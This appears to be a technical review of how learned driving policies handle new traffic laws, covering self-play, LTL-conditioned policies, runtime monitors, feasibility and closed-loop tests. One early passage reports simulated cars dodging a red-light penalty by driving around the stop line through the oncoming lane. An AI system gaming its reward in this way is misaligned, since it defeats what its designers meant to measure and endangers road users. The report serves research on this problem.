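The team's own reward-conditioned policy has ten weights, and they tested it at three settings intended to be aggressive, normal and cautious. The aggressive setting caused the most collisions, as expected, but the cautious one caused slightly more than the normal one, which the team attributes to hesitation in dense traffic. A more cautious setting is therefore not always safer, and a developer has to test the settings as well as train on them. The simulator had no traffic lights or stop signs, so these results concern driving style rather than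 obedience to traffic law.

The self-play policies of Sisask and colleagues did not learn to obey stop and yield lines. The lines were in their input, but the reward had no penalty for crossing them. The team left out the penalty because the Tartu map did not distinguish stop signs from yield signs, and they did not want cars to stop at every yield sign.

They built 63 scenes in which a car on a side road, behind such a line, would collide with a car on the main road unless one of them yielded. No cars collided, but the car on the main road yielded in 59 per cent of the scenes, although it had priority. Hiding the lines from the policy changed the outcome in one scene. After 57 years of simulated driving, the policy showed no sign in these tests of using the lines. Another 57 years would probably not have helped, since it lost nothing by ignoring them.

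In the CARLA simulator, the policies often drove past stop signs. The team reviewed 117 of these violations. In 62 per cent of them the car had no one to yield to, and in 14 per cent it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

The penalty for running a red light applied when a car crossed the stop line. The line covered only the lanes leading into the junction, so some cars avoided the penalty by driving around the line through the oncoming lane. Training on more data with the same reward would have reinforced this behavior.

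### Cheap simulation and recycled experience

The main reply to Liu and colleagues is that simulated data can now be generated quickly, even for policies that drive from images. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) presents Gigapixel, a simulator that draws vehicles as plain boxes and handles about 50,000 agent steps per second on one graphics processor. At that speed, it generates about 4.3 billion steps a day, or about 4.2 million for each of 1,024 regimes.

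Running a large network at every step now takes the larger share of the compute. The team therefore first trains a small policy by reinforcement learning, using exact positions instead of images. A larger network then drives from images and learns to imitate what the small policy would do in the situations the larger network gets into. Finally, the team adapts the image-processing part of the larger network to real camera data. On HUGSIM, a closed-loop benchmark with realistic images, the resulting planner scored 38.5, compared with 38.1 for the best version of the same planner trained on human trajectories. Performance improved with more simulated experience, but the team did not vary the traffic law.

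Developers can also reuse the same experience. In *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel, 2026), the learner acts under one ordinary reward but stores the reward's components, such as progress and effort, separately. In training, a program draws new weights for a stored step, recomputes the reward from the components, and updates the policy with those weights as input. For a car, the program could compute the penalty for a stored step at 45 km/h under limits of 30, 40 and 50 km/h without new driving.

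Nauman and colleagues tested this on three simulated bodies, with changes such as a different running speed or standing height. The average score on the changed objectives rose from 0.26 to 0.58, close to that of a version trained directly on those objectives with three times as many steps. Scores were lower for objectives that differed more from the original.

The same decline is likely with traffic rules. Recordings of driving at 50 km/h can teach a policy that 50 is now too fast, but they contain little about how to drive well at 30. Recomputing the reward also leaves the other cars in the recordings behaving as they did under the old limit.

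Liu and colleagues' objection about cost is therefore much weaker for reinforcement learning, although developers still have to write a reward that measures compliance with each law. The objection still holds for imitation learning. According to Distelzweig and colleagues, the nuPlan recordings contain 1,282 hours of driving, but they cover only four cities.

### Demonstrations of a law not yet in force

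Simulation and recomputed rewards cannot show how people would drive under a law that is not yet in force. Simulated agents follow the reward their designers wrote, and recomputing rewards only changes the scores of driving already recorded.

A lack of recordings of human drivers may not matter much for a new speed limit, because speeding is easy to measure. Yielding is harder to measure, and Sisask and colleagues have not found a general way to compute whether a car has yielded at a line. They suggest combining self-play with recordings of human drivers. But if a city changes who has priority at a type of junction, no recordings of people driving under the new rule exist until it takes effect.

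*TrafficSignBench* generated its 29,462 training trajectories using planners with hand-written constraints for each sign, such as braking hard before a stop line. Engineers could produce demonstrations of a future rule in the same way, as soon as they can write the constraint. The demonstrations would reflect the engineers' interpretation of the rule, and the best of the constrained planners succeeded in only 80.0 per cent of the test scenes.

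They also would not show how other people will adapt. When a street goes from 50 to 20 km/h, some drivers will follow a law-abiding car too closely or try to overtake it. A simulator can include such drivers, but its designers have to guess how many there will be.

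## Why rules that are new in kind fall outside the inputs

Liu and colleagues' remaining objection to giving a policy the law as an input is that the method "cannot deal with newly issued traffic laws". They don't argue for this, and it can't hold for every new law, because a new speed limit may only be a new value of an input the policy already has. The objection is more plausible for rules that are new in kind, for three reasons. The input may have no place for the rule, it may have a place that training gave no meaning, or the car may be unable to perceive the condition the rule depends on.

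### No place for the rule

The motorway policy of Wolf and colleagues receives a grid that covers the car's lane and up to two lanes on either side. For each lane, the grid gives the lane's type, either "normal" or "acceleration lane", and the distance to its end. It also gives the positions, speeds and headings of up to two vehicles ahead and one behind in each lane.

Suppose this policy drives on the example street, where the right-hand lane is reserved for buses from 7 to 9 a.m. The grid has no third lane type, no clock and no entry for the car's own vehicle class. If the traffic is the same at 6:59 and 7:01, the input is the same too, so the policy picks the same action. No choice of weights can make it use the lane at 6:59 and avoid it at 7:01.

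At the merge before the bridge, whether the car must let the next vehicle in depends on whether the last vehicle to go came from the car's own lane or the ending lane. The grid describes only the present, so it can be identical in both cases.

An engineer can enlarge the input, and Liu and colleagues expect to do so when their system has to handle several laws. But adding a third lane type requires new weights in the network's first layer, and those weights would be untrained.

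### A flag that was always zero

Suppose the developers anticipated reserved lanes and gave the policy a flag, z, which is 1 if the lane to the left is reserved and 0 otherwise. No road in training had a reserved lane, so z was always 0. Suppose also that the policy estimates the return of each action a with a linear function:

Q(s, a) = wₐ·x + uₐ·z

Here x is the list of ordinary inputs, wₐ holds their weights for action a, and uₐ is the weight on the flag. At each step, training compares this estimate with a target y, the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error ½(y − Q)². The gradient of that error with respect to uₐ is

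−(y − Q)·z = −(y − Q)·0 = 0

The adjustment to uₐ is zero however large the error is, so uₐ still has its random starting value after a million steps.

Many training algorithms also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With learning rate α and decay strength λ, the flag's weight after n steps is

uₐ(n) = (1 − αλ)ⁿ · uₐ(0)

If αλ is 0.00001, a million steps multiply the weight by about 0.00005, so almost nothing of it remains.

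The table shows what happens when someone switches the flag on. The car is behind a slow vehicle, and the lane to its left is now reserved, as in the simulated Olympic lane. The figures are invented for illustration, and the two training runs differ only in their random starting weights:

| Action | Flag off | Flag on, first run | Flag on, second run | Flag on, after weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
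| Move left into the reserved lane | 9.2 | 9.5 | 8.8 | 9.2 |
| Stay behind the slow vehicle | 9.0 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 9.0 |
| Move right | 8.9 | 9.3 | 8.7 | 8.9 |

In the first run, the flag makes the car more likely to enter the reserved lane. In the second, the car stays out of the lane, but only by chance. With weight decay, the flag has no effect and the car moves into the lane as before. The car drives identically in the two runs while the flag is off, so a test without a reserved lane would not reveal the difference.

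Coding "not reserved" as −1 instead of 0 doesn't help. Training now changes the flag's weight, but it also changes the function's constant term by the same amount in the opposite direction, so their sum keeps its random starting value. When the flag switches to +1, the estimate depends on that sum.

The gradient is also zero in a deep network. For every weight from the flag into the first layer, the gradient is the flag multiplied by an error signal from the later layers, so it is zero while the flag is off. Switching the flag on sends an arbitrary signal into trained layers, so the effect can vary from scene to scene.

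In the linear case, an engineer could set the weight for moving left to −100 by hand, and the car would stay out of the left lane. But the estimate for staying behind the slow vehicle would still include the possibility of overtaking on the left later, so the car might wait there even though the right-hand lane was free. A deep network usually has no single weight that an engineer could set this way.

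### Two meanings that fit the same data

Training measures error only on the training inputs. Two functions that agree on all of those inputs have the same error, so the data give no reason to prefer one to the other.

This can happen even if the flag does vary. Suppose the simulator included reserved lanes, but buses were always in them and never in ordinary lanes. "Keep out of lanes with the flag" and "keep out of lanes with buses" would then fit the data equally well. If a reserved lane has no bus in sight, a policy that learned the first rule will stay out, but one that learned the second may drive in. Which rule the network learns depends on its design, its starting weights and the training algorithm. More episodes of the same sort would not distinguish the two rules, but adding some with empty reserved lanes and some with buses in ordinary lanes could.

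Developers can include such episodes only for distinctions they have thought of. They don't know which meanings to separate for a law that nobody has yet proposed.

An input can also vary without affecting the reward, as did the stop and yield lines that the self-play policies of Sisask and colleagues ignored.

### Policies that receive a whole formula

The best reply to Liu and colleagues is to give the policy the rule itself, in a language it has learned to follow. A person who understands "not", "until" and "stop line" can obey a sentence that combines them in a new way. Researchers have trained policies to do the same with formulas in linear temporal logic.

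Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues (2021), in *LTL2Action*, present an influential version. Training works as follows:

1. At the start of each episode, a program draws a random formula and gives it to the agent along with its observations.
2. At each step, event detectors report which atomic propositions are true.
3. A program rewrites the formula so that only the outstanding part remains.
4. The agent earns 1 if the formula becomes true and −1 if it becomes false, and either result ends the episode.

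The rule for stopped school buses shows how the rewriting works. Its formula could be "(the car does not pass the bus) until (the stop arm is in)". The formula stays the same while the arm is out and the car waits. It becomes true if the arm goes in, or false if the car passes first. Because the rewritten formula always contains what is left to do, the agent doesn't need to remember what happened earlier.

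The main tests used a grid of 49 squares with 12 letters, each appearing twice. The agent had to reach some letters in a given order while avoiding others. More than 970 million such tasks were possible, so nearly every test formula was new. The best network scored an average reward of 0.98 on formulas of the size used in training. A version with extra preparatory training on formulas scored 0.97, and 0.99 when the sequences were up to twice as deep as in training. The score of this version fell to 0.64 when it had to handle three sequences in parallel instead of at most two. A network that received the formula without the rewriting scored only 0.32, even on formulas of the training size.

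Later methods cope better with complicated formulas. DeepLTL, by Jackermeier and Abate, turns the formula into an automaton and gives the policy a sequence of subgoals from it, each with something to reach and something to avoid. Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025), in *One Subgoal at a Time*, present GenZ-LTL, which gives the policy only the current subgoal. They compared the methods on the grid of letters and on a simulated robot that moves among coloured zones. The table shows how often each method satisfied formulas that were absent from training:

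| Test | LTL2Action | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 62% | 87% | 98% |
| Letters, more complex formulas | 24% | 76% | 95% |
| Coloured zones | 57% | 91% | 99% |
| Coloured zones, more complex formulas | 3–36%, depending on the formula | 87% | 98% |

The team that designed GenZ-LTL ran this comparison, so an independent test might show a smaller lead. But DeepLTL's results also support the main point that a policy can follow many new combinations of familiar propositions without retraining.

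Two further methods handle more combinations. DeepLTL treats "a and b" as a goal unrelated to a or b alone, but the method in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2025) can use what it has learned about a, b and the word "and" to achieve both at once. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) reports success with complex formulas on which existing methods fail.

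In principle, a policy of this type could therefore follow a new traffic rule that rearranges familiar conditions. If the propositions include "the light is red", "the car has stopped" and "the car turns right", the policy might follow a new rule that allows right turns on red, even though no formula in training allowed them.

A new proposition is harder to handle because LTL2Action represents each proposition as a one-hot vector, which has no position for a new one. A spare position would have been zero throughout training, just like the reserved-lane flag. According to Guo and colleagues, even replacing "blue" with "red" in a formula makes the earlier methods fail. Vaezipoor and colleagues suggest describing propositions by their features instead. They report that this let the agent handle unseen propositions in preliminary experiments, but say the idea needs further investigation.

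### New propositions of a familiar kind

GenZ-LTL did handle unseen propositions. The robot's sensors measure the distance to the nearest zone of each colour in every direction. Before the policy receives these readings, a program sorts them by their role in the current subgoal. One set gives the distances to the zone the robot has to reach, and the other gives the distance in each direction to the nearest zone it has to avoid. If a yellow zone is 3 metres away, a magenta one is 5 metres away in the same direction, and both are forbidden, the policy receives only the number 3.

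The policy therefore learns to reach one thing and avoid another. It never learns what "yellow" means, so it doesn't have to learn anything new to handle a new colour. Guo and colleagues trained it with four colours and then tested it on longer instructions with up to six new ones. It succeeded in 96 per cent of runs with the original four colours and 93 per cent with all ten, and it broke the rules in 2 per cent of runs in both cases.

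This makes Liu and colleagues' claim too strong. If a driving policy learned to stay out of whatever areas its input marked as forbidden, a program could mark a reserved lane, a flooded street or a parade route in the same way, so following the new law would not require the policy to learn a new task.

The method works only if the robot senses the new proposition in the same way as the old ones. For example, a policy trained only on propositions about areas can't follow a speed limit such as "stay below 30". Guo and colleagues say that adapting to propositions that need a different kind of sensing, such as those about the robot's speed or heading, remains an open challenge.

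*PlatoLTL* (Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) found that its test environments, including a robot arm and a pair of drones, did not meet GenZ-LTL's condition. It instead uses templates with blanks, such as "a drone is at position (x, y, z)". A small network for each template converts the values in the blanks into part of the instruction, so the policy can generalise to new values. A simulated four-legged robot trained this way completed 94.9 to 99.7 per cent of its runs across tasks with coloured zones.

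The templates must be defined before training. "The speed is below 30" and "the speed is below 20" can share a template, but "one car from the ending lane has just merged" would need another, with its own small network to train. The distinction between a new value and a rule that is new in kind therefore still applies within the formula.

Stating rules in ordinary language could let a planner follow some rules that are new in kind. In the planner of Zhang and colleagues, the language model BERT converts a sentence about the lane into numbers. All those numbers vary from sentence to sentence, so the zero-gradient argument does not apply to an unfamiliar sentence. "This lane is for trams only" might produce numbers close to those for "this lane is for buses only", and a planner trained with bus lanes might respond correctly. If no sentence in training reserved a lane for anyone, its response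 would be unreliable. Vaezipoor and colleagues point out that training on ordinary language requires people to build a large set of instructions and matching rewards by hand for each environment, whereas a program can generate formulas automatically.

All these experiments used grids, coloured zones or simulated robots, and none included traffic. Guo and colleagues outline a version for driving but did not test it. In that version, a perception program would mark other cars and pedestrians as things to avoid and the current lane as the place to stay.

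### Disguising the new rule as an old one

An engineer who has only an existing policy can try to express the new rule through inputs the policy has already learned to use. GenZ-LTL does this systematically by turning every forbidden colour into the same "avoid" reading, and its policy trains with those readings from the start. An engineer who adapts a policy after training has to find an existing input whose learned meaning is close enough to the new rule.

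The inputs of Wolf and colleagues offer several candidates for the reserved lane, although they do not propose using them for this purpose. They represent a missing lane by a special value, and in training they treated an attempt to move into a missing lane as a collision. If an engineer marks the bus lane as missing, the policy should stay out of it. This could work well on an empty road, but it fails in several ways:

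- **Buses.** The buses in the lane still appear in the grid, so the policy receives moving vehicles in a lane that does not exist, which is unlikely to have occurred in training. If the engineer removes the buses from the input as well, the car gets no warning when one pulls out in front of it.
- **Cars already in the lane.** At seven o'clock, a car that is in the lane suddenly has no lane. Its training covered attempts to enter a missing lane, but not how to leave one.
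- **Emergencies.** Marking the lane as missing gives the ban the same priority in the reward as avoiding collisions, so the policy has no reason to prefer swerving into an empty bus lane to hitting the car in front.

Another option is to mark the bus lane as an acceleration lane. In the merging scenario, the reward penalised cars on the main road for entering that lane, so the policy has learned a ban of about the right strength. But it has also learned that overtaking on the right is legal from an acceleration lane, and probably that the vehicles there are about to merge, which would not be true of a bus that stays in its lane.

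A third option is to add a false stationary vehicle to the bus lane in the grid, so that the policy would treat the lane as blocked. However, the grid has only two places for vehicles ahead in each lane, so the false vehicle could displace a real bus. A long reserved lane would also need a series of false vehicles, and the car might move into the gaps between them.

Closing a whole street is easier to express. If engineers remove the street from the map, nothing directs the car there, and a closure that applies to everyone also keeps other traffic out. Waymo took a similar measure when it updated its maps after its cars drove into standing water, though the company's account does not show how the maps affect its driving policy.

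A false stop line can express a rule that requires the car to wait. If a policy has learned to stop at red lights, a program could place a line in front of a stopped school bus and show the policy a red light until the bus retracts its stop arm. The car would probably wait. But the policy may have learned to expect cross traffic when its light is red, and it may have trained only with short waits, as Gigaflow's policy did.

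Yielding is harder still. To make the car let one vehicle merge before the bridge, a program could add a false, slow vehicle ahead so that the car drops back and opens a gap. The program would also have to detect which driver wants to merge, determine when the gap is large enough, and remove the false vehicle before the real one takes its place. It would then contain nearly all of the merging rule. It would be a rule-based planner that controls the car through false information, and sending the commands directly would be simpler and easier to test.

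No input can make a policy perform an action it doesn't have. For example, Wolf and colleagues' policy has five actions, and none of them switches on an indicator. If a new law required three seconds of signalling before a lane change, a separate program would have to operate the indicator and delay the manoeuvre.

### Perceiving the condition

Rule monitors and explicit planners avoid the first two problems because their rules are outside the network. An engineer can add a term to a formula without fitting it into a policy's inputs, and the formula defines what follows from the term, so its meaning doesn't have to be learned. A language model learns what "reserved for buses" means from text, before it is used for driving. But all three still need a way to determine whether a rule's condition is true on the road ahead.

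In the formula-based methods, the labelling function does this. It takes the current state and returns the atomic propositions that are true in it. Vaezipoor and colleagues assume it makes no errors. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2026), a later version of the work on combining propositions, lists the need for a correct labelling function as a limitation, and Cloete and colleagues leave uncertain and learned labelling functions to future work. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) drops the assumption and trains policies that have no labelling function to begin with. It names only one earlier method that could follow new tasks under those conditions.

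On a real street, a monitor can miss a violation without warning if the car doesn't detect the rule's condition. If the car doesn't detect that a lane is reserved, for example, the condition p in G(p ⇒ q) stays false, and the monitor accepts any plan that enters the lane. A planner that penalises violations would likewise add no penalty.

Detection errors therefore limit compliance, and editing the formula cannot remove that limit. Suppose the car recognises 95 per cent of reserved lanes and would enter half of all reserved lanes if nothing stopped it. Even with a perfect monitor and backup policy, it will enter 2.5 per cent of them, because it misses 5 per cent and enters half of those.

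Vision-language models can help because they have no fixed list of sign categories and may be able to describe a sign that a car's detector was never trained to recognise. They still make mistakes, as GPT-4o did on a few of the recorded street scenes in tests by Cai and colleagues.

Rules differ in how much the car has to perceive. For the morning bus lane, a clock gives the hour, the car's vehicle class never changes, and a map or a published traffic order can give the lane's location. The car then only needs to know its own position, and doesn't have to read the sign. For the merge before the bridge, a map can show where the lane ends, but the car has to watch the traffic to know whose turn it is.

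The school-bus rule also depends on whether the bus's signals are active, which no map contains. Waymo's remote assistant in Austin got the status of the signals wrong.

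## Whether overriding a policy keeps the car lawful and safe

Overriding the policy can fail even if the car perceives the road without error and its rule monitor contains the right formula. Rejecting an unlawful plan helps only if a lawful alternative exists and the car finds it in time. Liu and colleagues argue that their system always finds one, but they rely on two strong assumptions.

### What the compliance argument assumes

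The monitor has approved every path the car drives, either at this step or an earlier one. This keeps the car lawful only if the prediction module correctly forecasts what other road users will do, as Liu and colleagues assume. Suppose the law requires a gap of 12 metres before a car pulls back in after overtaking, and the monitor accepts a plan that leaves 13. If the overtaken car accelerates at 1 m/s² for two seconds, it travels 2 metres further than predicted. The gap is then 11 metres, and the approved manoeuvre is unlawful.

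An engineer can add a safety margin, but no margin covers everything other drivers might do. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with a Safety Guarantee for Automated Driving* (2020) proves that a planner with a fail-safe trajectory is safe, but only if the surrounding vehicles obey the traffic rules.

The argument also requires that the car can continue lawfully from the end of every accepted path. For this, Liu and colleagues rely on ending each path with the car in a lane, at a legal speed and with no sideways movement. This worked in their case studies, but they do not prove that it is always enough, and there are exceptions. Two seconds before seven in the morning, a car in the middle of the lane that becomes a bus lane at seven meets all three conditions but probably cannot leave in time. A car overtaking a long truck just before a no-overtaking sign can also meet them, but may still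 be beside the truck when it reaches the sign.

Under the general requirement in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a finite trajectory is safe if it stays within the allowed states and ends in a known invariant set, a set of states in which the backup controller can keep the system indefinitely. Liu and colleagues' monitor tests the first condition, but they assume the second.

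### How far ahead the monitor must look

A car travelling at speed v and braking at a constant rate b needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. At 15 m/s (54 km/h), with braking of 3 m/s², that is

15² / (2 × 3) = 37.5 m

If half a second passes before the brakes act, the car travels another 7.5 metres, so it needs 45 metres in total.

A monitor with a range of 40 metres therefore detects the stop line at a red light too late. The car is 32.5 metres from the line when it starts to brake, crosses it at about 5.5 m/s and stops 5 metres beyond it. Braking at 3.5 m/s² would have stopped the car before the line, so on a dry road it could make up for the delay by braking harder. On a wet road, or with another car close behind, it might not be able to.

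Many planners look ahead for a fixed time, so the distance they cover depends on the car's speed. Huang and colleagues' planner looks two seconds ahead and replans every half second. In their experiments the car starts at 15 m/s, at which two seconds cover only 30 metres. Their learned estimate of future compliance extends this range somewhat. It began to fall about 70 metres before a no-overtaking sign, while the comparison method reacted 50 metres before the sign, the distance at which it detected signs. Their evidence consists of training curves and maps of the estimates, with no count of violations.

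The time needed to find an alternative also matters. Lin and colleagues define the time-to-comply as the last moment before a violation from which a lawful trajectory still exists. In their junction example, the planned trajectory would break the priority rule after 1.8 seconds, and the time-to-comply was 1.0 seconds. Their repair program found an alternative in 0.19 seconds. A planner that samples new paths took 1.8 seconds and one that solves an optimisation problem took 2.4 seconds, so both would have finished too late in a moving car.

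### A lawful plan at every step

A planner is recursively feasible if having an acceptable plan at one step ensures it will have one at the next. The monitor with a 40-metre range fails this test. When the car is 41 metres from the line, the monitor accepts a plan to continue at 15 m/s. One metre later, no lawful plan exists, given the half-second delay and braking of 3 m/s².

The usual remedy is to require every plan to end in a state where the car can lawfully remain, such as standing still behind the line. At the next step, the planner can drop the part of the old plan that the car has already driven and extend the stop at the end. If the forecast has not become worse, the planner therefore has at least one acceptable plan. *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses this argument with sets of positions that other vehicles could reach. Its proof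 holds only if the space it treats as safe does not shrink when the forecast is updated.

For the example, the requirement means that the car must always be able to stop within the distance that the monitor has checked. With a delay of d seconds and a range of 40 metres, its speed must satisfy

v·d + v²/6 ≤ 40

The table shows what this means for different delays. The last two are the response times of the language-model system that Cai and colleagues tested, first with rule numbers only and then with a full explanation:

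| Delay | Stopping distance at 15 m/s | Highest speed with a 40 m range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5 m | 15.5 m/s |
| 0.5 s | 45.0 m | 14.1 m/s |
| 0.67 s | 47.6 m | 13.6 m/s |
| 2 s | 67.5 m | 10.6 m/s |

A car that waited two seconds at every step for the language model to interpret the traffic rules would have to drive at 38 km/h instead of 54. It can avoid most of this slowdown if the model interprets the rules of a street before the car arrives. The delay remains a problem for anything the car can see only at short range, such as a handwritten sign at roadworks.

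Choosing a final state is harder for traffic law than for collisions. *Safe Trajectory Tracking in Uncertain Environments* (2020) relies on a safe set in which the car meets even constraints that nobody knew beforehand. It notes that many applications treat standing still as safe, but that engineers must design the set carefully for each use. Standing still is lawful behind a stop line, but usually not in the middle of a junction or in a motorway lane. A new law can also make a stopping place unlawful, so engineers who edit the monitor's formula must also check that its plans still end in lawful states.

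A shield's solver does this check by calculation, but it needs a model of the traffic. The review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that building a function that guarantees lasting feasibility remains difficult in complex driving scenes. One approach it covers uses a predefined backup policy to define the set of recoverable states, again under stated assumptions.

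### Driving in situations the policy did not choose

An override also changes the situations the policy has to drive in. A policy that normally overtakes slow vehicles will rarely have followed one for several minutes during training. If a new law closes the overtaking lane, the policy may have to do this every day.

*Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) describes this effect for robots with safety filters. The filter changes some of the robot's actions, the actions determine the later states, and the robot ends up in states that its demonstrations cover less well. Suppose a driving policy makes a mistake in 0.1 per cent of familiar situations and 2 per cent of unfamiliar ones. If overrides raise the share of unfamiliar situations from 1 to 20 per cent, its overall error rate rises from about 0.12 to 0.48 per cent, although its weights have not changed. (These figures are invented for illustration.)

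A learned backup policy can have the same problem. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) describes a learned backup trained mainly on states in which the main controller was about to enter the unsafe region. One filter switched to this backup too readily and had violations in 11 of 50 trials, compared with 1 of 50 for another filter. Switching to a backup more readily as a precaution can therefore make a system less safe. The backup policy of Liu and colleagues avoids this problem because it computes its paths from explicit rules, but the learned policy still has to drive well when it regains control.

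Developers can prepare a policy for overrides before knowing which law will cause them. *Intervention-Robust VLA* proposes demonstrating a wider range of ways to complete each task, because it is generally infeasible to predict exactly which states a filter will produce. For a car, this could mean training on many drives in which overtaking was impossible, whatever the reason.

Training with the filter switched on would also expose the policy to such situations, but the policy may come to depend on the filter. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026), simulated agents were trained with a filter and then tested without it. Those trained with one learning algorithm collided in 98.3 per cent of episodes, and those trained with another in 8.0 per cent. While a filter is active, a dangerous action and its safe replacement can have the same result, so training does little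 to favour the safe one. After extra training to imitate the filtered behaviour, the agents had no collisions in the original setting, but they still collided in 2 to 13 per cent of episodes when the number of agents was increased to 16.

### Proposing the same unlawful plan again

A policy that wasn't trained on the new rule will keep proposing actions that break it. This does no harm if the rule soon stops applying. For example, when Lin and colleagues tested their repair program at a stop line in CARLA, the rule allowed the car to go once it had waited three seconds.

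A closed lane is different because waiting does not open it. If the road has no other free lane, the backup policy has to keep the car behind the vehicle in front. If that vehicle has broken down, the car stays there indefinitely without breaking the rule.

A turn ban can cause the same problem at the route level. If the navigation system still directs the car to turn left, the monitor rejects the turn and the policy has no other way to reach its goal. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that earlier filters mainly check local matters such as collisions and road boundaries. It proposes also checking whether the car can still reach its remaining checkpoints after a command, within its budget and without entering restricted areas.

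*TrafficSignBench* measures the gap between obeying a rule and completing a trip. Its reference planners, which have direct access to the applicable rule, complied in 94.3 to 98.4 per cent of cases, but they complied and reached their destination in only 64.3 to 80.0 per cent. These planners follow explicit rules and no monitor overrides them, so the figures show that a car driving lawfully can still fail to reach its destination even when the planner has the rule.

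The simplest improvement is to send the new rule to the navigation system as well as the monitor, so that the planned route avoids the banned turn. If an obstruction is not on any map, the car could count repeated rejections and, after a set time, request a new route or call a remote assistant. Both measures leave the policy's weights unchanged.

### When obeying one rule breaks another

Suppose an ambulance comes up behind the car and the only free space is in a lane reserved for other vehicles. Liu and colleagues' formula for reserved lanes has no exception for emergencies. If a second formula requires the car to make way, every possible path violates one of the two formulas.

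Their system would then follow the stored path, which passed the test before the ambulance arrived and so may keep the car in the ambulance's way. The backup policy cannot select the least serious violation, because its yes-or-no formula gives the same result for moving half a metre into the reserved lane and driving along its whole length.

The need to avoid a collision can create a similar conflict. If the only way to avoid a pedestrian leads into the reserved lane, the backup policy discards that path as unlawful. Liu and colleagues did not test such conflicts.

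If engineers know about the exception in advance, they can write it into the reserved-lane formula. For other cases they can rank the rules, as in a rulebook. Huang and colleagues, for example, rank a safe following distance above the no-overtaking sign, and the sign above the ban on driving faster than traffic to the left. The system can then choose a path even when none is fully lawful, but engineers can no longer guarantee that every path the car drives satisfies every formula. Lin and colleagues conclude that a fail-safe mechanism is essential whenever repair fails.

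### What closed-loop tests have measured

*REDriver* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed comparison for traffic law. It adds an enforcement program to Apollo, an open-source driving system, and tests it in a simulator against a formal version of the Chinese rules for traffic lights. If a planned trajectory's margin of compliance, called its robustness, falls below a threshold, the program changes the part of the plan that would raise the margin most effectively.

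The table shows the number of lawful runs out of 100 at each of three junctions, with the share of plans that the program changed in brackets:

| Junction | Apollo alone | Threshold 0 | Threshold 0.6 | Threshold 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double-lined | 40 | 73 (5%) | 98 (6%) | 81 (17%) |
| Single-direction | 18 | 26 (3%) | 91 (3%) | 24 (41%) |
| T-junction, heavy traffic | 45 | 41 (9%) | 55 (8%) | 39 (52%) |

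A threshold of 0 leaves no margin for wrong predictions, and the program sometimes acts too late. At 1.2, the program changes many plans that were already lawful, and compliance falls again. The best setting changed fewer than one plan in ten. The computation took at most 12 milliseconds, during which a car at 15 m/s travels less than 20 centimetres.

The T-junction improved least because Apollo sometimes issued a stop command to avoid a crash. This command overrides the planned trajectory, so the repair had no effect. In those runs, avoiding a collision conflicted with obeying traffic law, and the designers had good reason to put collision avoidance first.

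Enforcement did not slow the car down, and at the double-lined junction it cut the average journey from 71 to 45 seconds. But Apollo's violations at that junction and the single-direction one came from hesitating at green lights, and the program made it drive on. A rule that closes a lane or bans a turn would probably lengthen the journey.

The choice of scenes also limits the result. Sun and colleagues used junctions where Apollo was known to break the law, so they measured how often enforcement corrects a violation but not how often it disrupts lawful driving elsewhere. *PC-Diffuser* (2026), a collision filter for a learned planner, includes a test set of 68 scenes in which the planner always collides without the filter, so the filter cannot increase the collision rate there. New collisions could appear only in the ordinary scenes, which the team also tests.

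A monitor also cannot count violations that its formulas leave out. In *μDrive* (2024), which also works with Apollo, two scenarios ended in crashes because vehicles failed to yield at a junction. The monitoring software did not flag a violation in either scenario because it could not check complicated rights of way.

*Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) tests a layer that corrects a learned planner's plans to avoid collisions, not to obey traffic law. On 220 routes with the planner VAD, collisions fell from 117 to 97, and from 8.19 to 5.62 per kilometre. Route completion rose by 15.8 points, so correcting a learned planner need not reduce its progress.

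That result depended on a term that rewards moving forward. When the team removed it in a test on 36 routes, collisions fell from 10 to 2, but the car also covered much less distance. A car can have few collisions or violations because it hardly moved, so a test of an override also has to report progress.

Open-loop tests cannot replace these closed-loop ones, because the two can give conflicting results. In *CriticalScenes* (2026), further training on dangerous scenes cut the closed-loop collision rate of the planner SparseDrive from 52.7 to 28.2 per cent, even though its plans moved further from the recorded trajectories. Another planner, UniAD, improved greatly in the open-loop test, but its closed-loop collision rate fell only from 66.7 to 65.2 per cent.

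None of these closed-loop tests introduces a new traffic law after training and then reports violations, collisions and progress with and without the override. Liu and colleagues introduced new laws but did not publish these figures. *EvoPlan* (2026) tests a rule shield in closed loop on Bench2Drive and counts collisions, red-light violations, completed routes and overrides, which are the right quantities to measure. But its rules come from recorded driving in nuPlan, so they describe how people already drive rather than what a new law would require.
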